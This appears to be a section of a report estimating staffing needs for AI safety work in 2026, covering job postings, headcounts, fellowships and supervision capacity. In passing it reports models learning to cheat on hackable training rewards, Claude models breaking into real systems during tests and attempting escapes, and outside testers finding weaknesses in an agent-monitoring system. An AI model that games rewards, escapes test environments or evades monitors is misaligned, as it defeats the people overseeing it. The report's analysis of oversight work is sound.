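UK AISI is the most explicit about the skills it wants. It advertised for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, with a deadline of 7 June 2026, to join a team that studies whether people can still trust tests of AI models. Every applicant had to be able to build, supervise and coordinate AI agents while checking the quality of their work. Scientists also needed good research taste and the ability to find flaws in arguments that a system is safe.

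| Opening | Directing AI agents | Evaluation | Research judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, AGI Safety and Alignment (Farquhar and Shah) | Central to engineering interviews | Part of the team's research | Good choices under uncertainty |
| Anthropic, Alignment Science | No mention in the requirements | Among the sample projects | No mention in the requirements |
| OpenAI, Alignment Science | No mention | A main duty | "Quantitative taste" |
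| OpenAI, Agent Safety | No mention | A main duty, using real incidents | "Excellent judgment" |
| UK AISI, Model Transparency | A requirement for everyone | A main duty | Taste, for scientists |

Every row includes evaluation. This is encouraging for plans like the one Chen and colleagues propose, in which people build the tests and agents search for methods that pass them. Other openings also involve evaluation. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* role concerns whether people can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, and how to measure that. UK AISI's *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* role, on its red team, includes developing new evaluation methods.

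None of these advertisements is for someone whose main job is to review AI-produced research. Companies may be adding that work to everyone's job, which would make the amount of reviewing hard to see from outside. The risk is that staff will neglect reviewing because nobody measures it.

Openings for Connectors are rarer and less definite. In August 2026, UK AISI's *Expression of Interest* invited researchers whose ideas about controlling future AI agents didn't fit its existing agenda, but offered only to contact them if a suitable position came up. FAR.AI, a non-profit alignment institute, mainly wants scientists to speed up its existing agendas, but its *Research Scientist* advertisement also invites senior researchers with a strong vision to propose their own. Both make exceptions for unusual candidates. They don't yet amount to the shift that employers predicted in 2025, though the two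 years given in that prediction aren't over.

Amplifiers have a clearer place. OpenAI's *Research Program Manager, Alignment* posting describes someone who writes project plans and takes charge of important safety work that no one else owns. Agents could draft the plans, but someone with standing in the company still has to get busy people to follow them.

### Engineers who put research into products

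The second study distinguishes people at large AI companies who explore new safety ideas from those who build these ideas into products. The product work is hard to learn elsewhere. It requires reducing a harmful behaviour without making the model worse at programming or following instructions, while many other teams are changing the same system. It also takes years of software engineering experience, and companies mostly fill these jobs with their own engineers, who already know the system.

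Both of Anthropic's experiments with automated researchers left this kind of work unfinished. If agents produce a hundred promising methods a year instead of five, the company needs either many more of these engineers or a way to choose the few methods worth their time.

Google DeepMind expects its safety team to spend a growing share of its effort putting research into practice. Part of the reason is that Farquhar and Shah expect safety in the near future to depend on controls, which are measures that keep an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to. This affects staffing estimates because a company can't quickly hire people for this work from a training programme. It has to take them off its own products, which has a commercial cost.

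### A hundred and fifty engineers on loan

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences in early April 2026. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers also left model training temporarily to work on security and safeguards. Each team could return once it had met strict criteria, and most had done so by early summer.

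If each of the 150 engineers spent two to three months on this, the work took 25 to 38 person-years. The group was larger than the hundred people Leike had expected his whole Superalignment team to reach. The engineers needed to know how to restrict access to systems and watch for unusual activity, but few would have needed to know any alignment theory.

Automation was one of the causes. Anthropic was running so many autonomous agents internally that its usual access controls were no longer enough, and its newest model had become valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. A plan for a million virtual researchers also needs people to secure the computers the researchers run on and limit what they can access. Neither Leike's estimate of a hundred people nor Finnveden's 15,000 researchers per month of lead includes these people.

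The April work also paid too little attention to evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests in an outside company's environment, which was mistakenly left connected to the internet. Afterwards, Anthropic paused some tests, moved the riskiest to better-isolated systems, and built a monitor that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person, who has to be available to respond.

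These needs seem likely to last. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says that many of its goals in security, safeguards, alignment and policy will require people from many departments. The OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), which includes an AI-generated summary, reports that the company was hiring 32 specialists to prevent its models from helping with crimes such as fraud or weapons development. In May 2026, the Effective Altruism job board listed an OpenAI opening for a data-centre security engineer directly above one for a misalignment researcher. Counts of "safety staff" may include all or none of these people.

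### People who check the training tasks

The same post from Anthropic describes a shortage of human checkers that no automation plan had predicted in detail. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises sets of tasks, called environments, and earns rewards for success. If a model can earn rewards by cheating, it may learn to cheat elsewhere.

An automated system reviewed the environments, but a person had to decide about each one it flagged. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes for about a month and rebuilt the process. That month it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards open to cheating, and reinstated them only after they were repaired and passed a new review. At the end of August, a person had still not looked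 at some of the riskier environments.

More reviewers would have shortened the queue but not solved the whole problem. In some cases, the monitor correctly flagged an environment, but a human reviewer dismissed the warning as a false alarm, so the faulty environment stayed in training. Anthropic has not published how often this happened, but it is one of the few documented cases in which people were given the right answer and overruled it. The work was also fairly concrete, whereas Bowkis and colleagues worry about much vaguer judgements.

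The company responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning and planning to work more closely with the people who build the environments. Both measures improve review without requiring more staff, though they probably make each decision slower.

### Checkers from outside

In 2023, Leike wanted independent people to audit OpenAI's models but didn't say how many. Some of that work was under way by late 2026. In October and November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research also spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses.

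That exercise took about six person-weeks, very little compared with the effort of building such a system. It suggests that a few skilled outsiders can find problems a company's own staff have missed, though it doesn't show that they found all of them.

METR is expanding, and said in an August advertisement that it wanted to run more evaluations, faster and more reliably, after spending three months on an industry-wide risk assessment programme. It has also sought a digital forensics and incident response (DFIR) investigator to work inside an AI company for up to several weeks at a time, probably with one to four METR colleagues, as quoted in flyingpenguin's critical blog post *METR DFIR Role*.

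The number of outside investigators needed depends mainly on whether they visit companies periodically or work there permanently. Investigating five companies three times a year each, in four-week visits by teams of two to five people, would take 120 to 300 person-weeks, or about three to seven full-time staff. Permanent teams of the same size at each company would require 10 to 25 people in total. Neither figure is large, but METR would need people who understand frontier models and security, and who can stand up to a company that controls what they see.

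Outside evaluation groups also have more to do than before, and those that used to need mainly researchers now need security engineers as well. After the July incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to follow new practices. Before a test, the organisation should have the model try to escape from the isolated environment, under close human supervision. It should also confirm that the task can be solved, since a model facing an impossible task may look for a way around it. During the test, it should monitor the model's actions throughout.

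Government pay makes recruitment harder. In its advertisement for the Model Transparency team, UK AISI expected to offer most successful applicants £85,000–£95,000, while Anthropic offered $350,000–$500,000 for its alignment opening. At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, the institute's offer is about a third of the bottom of Anthropic's range, before counting Anthropic shares or the institute's generous pension. The institute's duties include reviewing companies' safety cases, so the people it most needs are people those companies would also like to hire.

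## How many safety researchers there are and how many are in training

In September 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated that there were about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in other safety work, such as policy and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 were about 300 and 100. Technical AI safety includes work other than alignment, such as protecting models from misuse, so the number of alignment researchers is smaller.

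There seems to be no comparable count for 2026. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed about three years of publications on hiring in the field and reported that she couldn't find a reliable 2026 headcount. If the technical field kept growing by 21% a year, the rate McAleese calculated, it had about 730 FTEs by September 2026. That projection and the other calculations in this section are this report's own, except where the text names a source.

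### How McAleese counted

McAleese used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations, then looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. He describes the final number for each organisation as an intuitive guess. A reader noticed that his technical list, which had about 70 entries, included one organisation twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40.

Other figures for some of the same organisations are higher:

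| Organisation | McAleese's technical count | Another figure |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 30 | More than 40, according to a reader |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research centre | 10 | About 18, according to someone who works there |
| OpenAI | 15 | About 200 on all safety work, according to Kolter in 2026 |

Kolter's number is later and covers much more than alignment. But if all 200 people belonged on the list, counting them would raise the technical total by almost a third.

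The count of 40 for Anthropic also looks low, or it quickly became outdated. Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part in its own fellowship since early 2025, and over 35% of those in past cohorts joined the company to work full-time on safety. If 150 of the 200 have finished, Anthropic has hired more than 50 safety staff from this programme alone.

The list also leaves out people who do safety research at organisations that don't call it that, especially universities. Readers pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. The list also overcounts some organisations. It includes 20 technical FTEs at MATS, which mainly trains researchers, and 25 non-technical FTEs at an institute where one employee thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant.

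The growth rate is less reliable than the totals. McAleese gave each organisation its 2025 size for every year since it was founded, so he counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010. This makes the early field look too large and its growth too slow. But the 2025 list also includes organisations he had missed in 2022, so some of the apparent doubling comes from better counting. One reader estimated from the size of his past revisions that he might still be undercounting by 50–100%, which would put the technical field at 900 to 1,200.

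Higher estimates use a broader definition. According to the wiki page *Safety Research & Resources*, 80,000 Hours puts the number of people working on major AI risks at "several thousand", including researchers at large AI companies and in academia. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, a post from April 2026, mentions "a few thousand researchers" without explaining the figure. The narrower count is probably closer to the number of people who could judge alignment research for a company, because many people in the broader count have never worked on the problem full-time.

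### Where the 2,000 fellows come from

Most newcomers to safety research now start with a research fellowship, in which they work on a project with an experienced mentor for a few months. The April post gives a forecast of 2,000–2,500 people completing one in 2026. A footnote attributes the range to a separate analysis that combined public and private information and extrapolated from data up to late 2024. Zurek gives the same range without a calculation of her own, so her figure shouldn't count as a second estimate.

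The 20 programmes behind the figure include MATS and Anthropic's fellowship, but also part-time and remote programmes and several that mainly train people for policy work. The post announces a new programme for people who don't want to be researchers, so its organisers had a reason to emphasise how many researchers others were training. But a large increase is plausible. MATS had 446 fellows in its first four years and has since moved to three cohorts a year (MATS, 2026). At about 120 fellows per cohort, it would train about 360 people a year.

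### Hundreds of applicants and some empty places

Zurek found, in research she had not yet published, that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that the fellowship accepted about 1% of applicants, for a cohort of ten.

MATS is larger and less selective. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the summer 2026 cohort, 2,203 people applied and 126 (5.7%) received offers.

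These rates can overstate the share of people the field turns away, because one person can apply to many programmes. If 1,000 people each apply to the same ten programmes, and each programme has 30 places, every programme has an acceptance rate of 3%. If nobody accepts more than one place, 300 of the 1,000 people, or 30%, get in somewhere.

Zurek also reports that many programmes take fewer people than they have room for. She suggests that the policy programmes among them may have too few applicants who meet their basic requirements. Or they may overlook good candidates, since even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well and reviewers have little time for each application.

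The number of available mentors limited the size of the MATS cohort in summer 2026. Mentors ranked 189 applicants as people they might take, and 63 of those applicants ended up on a waiting list. With enough mentors, the cohort could have been 50% larger, assuming the mentors were right about everyone they ranked.

Most applicants never reached a mentor. Language models scored the materials of the 1,991 people who had passed the first screening, and this stage removed 1,187 of them. For the empirical track, which covers experimental research, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Half of the execution score was for machine-learning engineering. Of the 126 offers, 107 went to people who had listed the empirical track among their interests.

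This suits employers who want Iterators but fits the expected shift towards Connectors less well. The research-skills score may capture some research taste, but applicants who have never chosen a research question have little evidence of it to offer.

### Three or four newcomers for every researcher

If 2,000–2,500 people finish fellowships in a year and 600 people work in technical safety, there are 3.3 to 4.2 new fellows for each existing researcher. The ratio falls quickly under reasonable corrections:

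| Correction, added to those above it | Fellows | Technical researchers | Fellows per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (middle of the range) | 2,250 | 600 | 3.8 |
| A fifth of fellows do policy work | 1,800 | 600 | 3.0 |
| A tenth of the rest are counted twice | 1,620 | 600 | 2.7 |
| The field has grown by 21% since 2025 | 1,620 | 730 | 2.2 |
| The true number of researchers is 2,000 | 1,620 | 2,000 | 0.8 |

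The share of policy fellows is a guess, but there is some evidence on double counting. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes and found that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship. About 11% had done another one afterwards. The fellowships may have been in different years, which would make the double counting smaller. But Clay relied on LinkedIn, where people are less likely to mention less prestigious programmes.

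The ratio also compares people with full-time equivalents. If every fellow worked full-time for ten weeks of a 50-week year, 2,250 fellows would add only 450 person-years of research. Their effect on the field depends much more on what they do after the fellowship.

### How many fellows find safety jobs

Clay found that about 80% of the alumni were working in AI safety. According to Zurek, MATS reports a similar share for its alumni who took part before 2025. Clay calls his figure directional because he produced it quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of which jobs counted. He could also include only people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention it. A 2025 survey of MATS alumni has the same weakness, as only 123 people answered and MATS (2026) warns that engaged and successful alumni were overrepresented.

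The 80% can't apply to all of this year's fellows unless the field is growing far faster than McAleese's counts suggest. If 80% of 1,620 technical fellows found safety jobs, about 1,300 people would join the technical field in a year. Between 2022 and 2025, the field grew by about 100 FTEs a year. The missing organisations and the recent growth of fellowships explain some of the difference. But Clay studied programmes that he thought could lead directly to a job, while the 2026 forecast also includes programmes that people often do earlier. Zurek suspects that short and remote programmes keep fewer people in the field.

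Advertised jobs suggest that many fellows will struggle to find work in the field. On 17 June 2026, AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) found 69 open roles at eight safety organisations, not counting the large AI companies. It classed 46% of them as senior by title and 6%, or about four jobs, as open to people early in their careers. That is very few for a field that trains thousands of people a year. However, these figures are one website's reading of the advertisements on a single day, and organisations fill many jobs without advertising them.

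### How many juniors the field can supervise

Fellowships need less senior time than jobs do. On its *Summer 2025* page, MATS promised fellows at least one hour a week with their mentor. At that minimum, a ten-week fellowship takes ten hours of a mentor's time, so 2,250 fellowships would take 22,500 hours, or about what 11 people work in a year. A junior employee who needs five hours of supervision a week, as in the earlier example, takes 240 hours in a 48-week year. An organisation with limited senior time can therefore train many more people than it can employ.

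Suppose each experienced researcher can spend eight hours a week on supervision, and each junior needs two years of it:

| Researchers who can supervise | Juniors they can support at once | New juniors they can take each year |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 120 | 60 |
| 150 | 240 | 120 |
| 300 | 480 | 240 |
| 1,000 | 1,600 | 800 |

McAleese's earlier count helps to choose a row. If it takes four years of safety research to become a good supervisor, anyone who qualified by September 2026 had started by September 2022, when the technical field had about 300 FTEs. Some of those people have since left, and others may be poor supervisors. So 300 is roughly the maximum number of good supervisors, unless the count missed many people or the field recruits experienced researchers from elsewhere. Even in the last row, which would require a much larger field, there are places for fewer than half of this year's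 fellows.

On these numbers, a high ratio of fellows to researchers mainly lets employers be more selective, and doesn't show that the field can grow quickly. Doubling the number of fellowships would take up some of the mentors' time, and would add very few researchers if the existing ones are already supervising as many people as they can.

The field could support more juniors by dividing the supervision. Zurek points out that a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. If a manager took over three of each junior's five weekly hours of supervision, covering tasks such as planning and keeping the project on schedule, each experienced researcher could support four juniors instead of 1.6. With 150 experienced researchers, the field could then support 600 juniors. This would take 60 managers, each supervising for 30 hours a week.

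Managers are also hard to find. The post from April reports that research jobs often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while jobs such as programme management may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom only zero to five meet the core requirements. It estimates that programmes for non-researchers will train only about 300 people in 2026. The organisers want more people to take this path, but their account is consistent with Zurek's interviews with senior operations staff.

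### How long it takes to become a supervisor

Nobody appears to have measured how long it takes a new fellow to be able to supervise others. The four-year figure used above is an assumption. The researchers who contributed ideas to Anthropic's August experiment had an average of 2.5 years' experience, but that doesn't show they could lead a team.

Some of the employers MATS interviewed said that a three-month fellowship was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision. MATS offers some fellows an extension of 6 to 12 months, which gives employers more evidence. Other employers wanted four-week work trials so that they could assess four to five times as many people. These trials could help them find the few newcomers who are already independent, but would do little to train the rest.

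Experienced people from other fields might be ready to supervise sooner. Participants in the discussions behind *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist roles in weeks, while the professional judgement those roles require takes years or even decades to develop. Learning enough for research may take longer, as it does for Iterators from outside the field. But even if it takes a year, a scientist who has run a laboratory could be supervising others by the end of 2027.

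A new graduate who finishes a first fellowship in December 2026 and needs four more years will be ready at the end of 2030. If the critical 6–12 months of alignment work begin before then, most of this year's fellows will still need supervision themselves.
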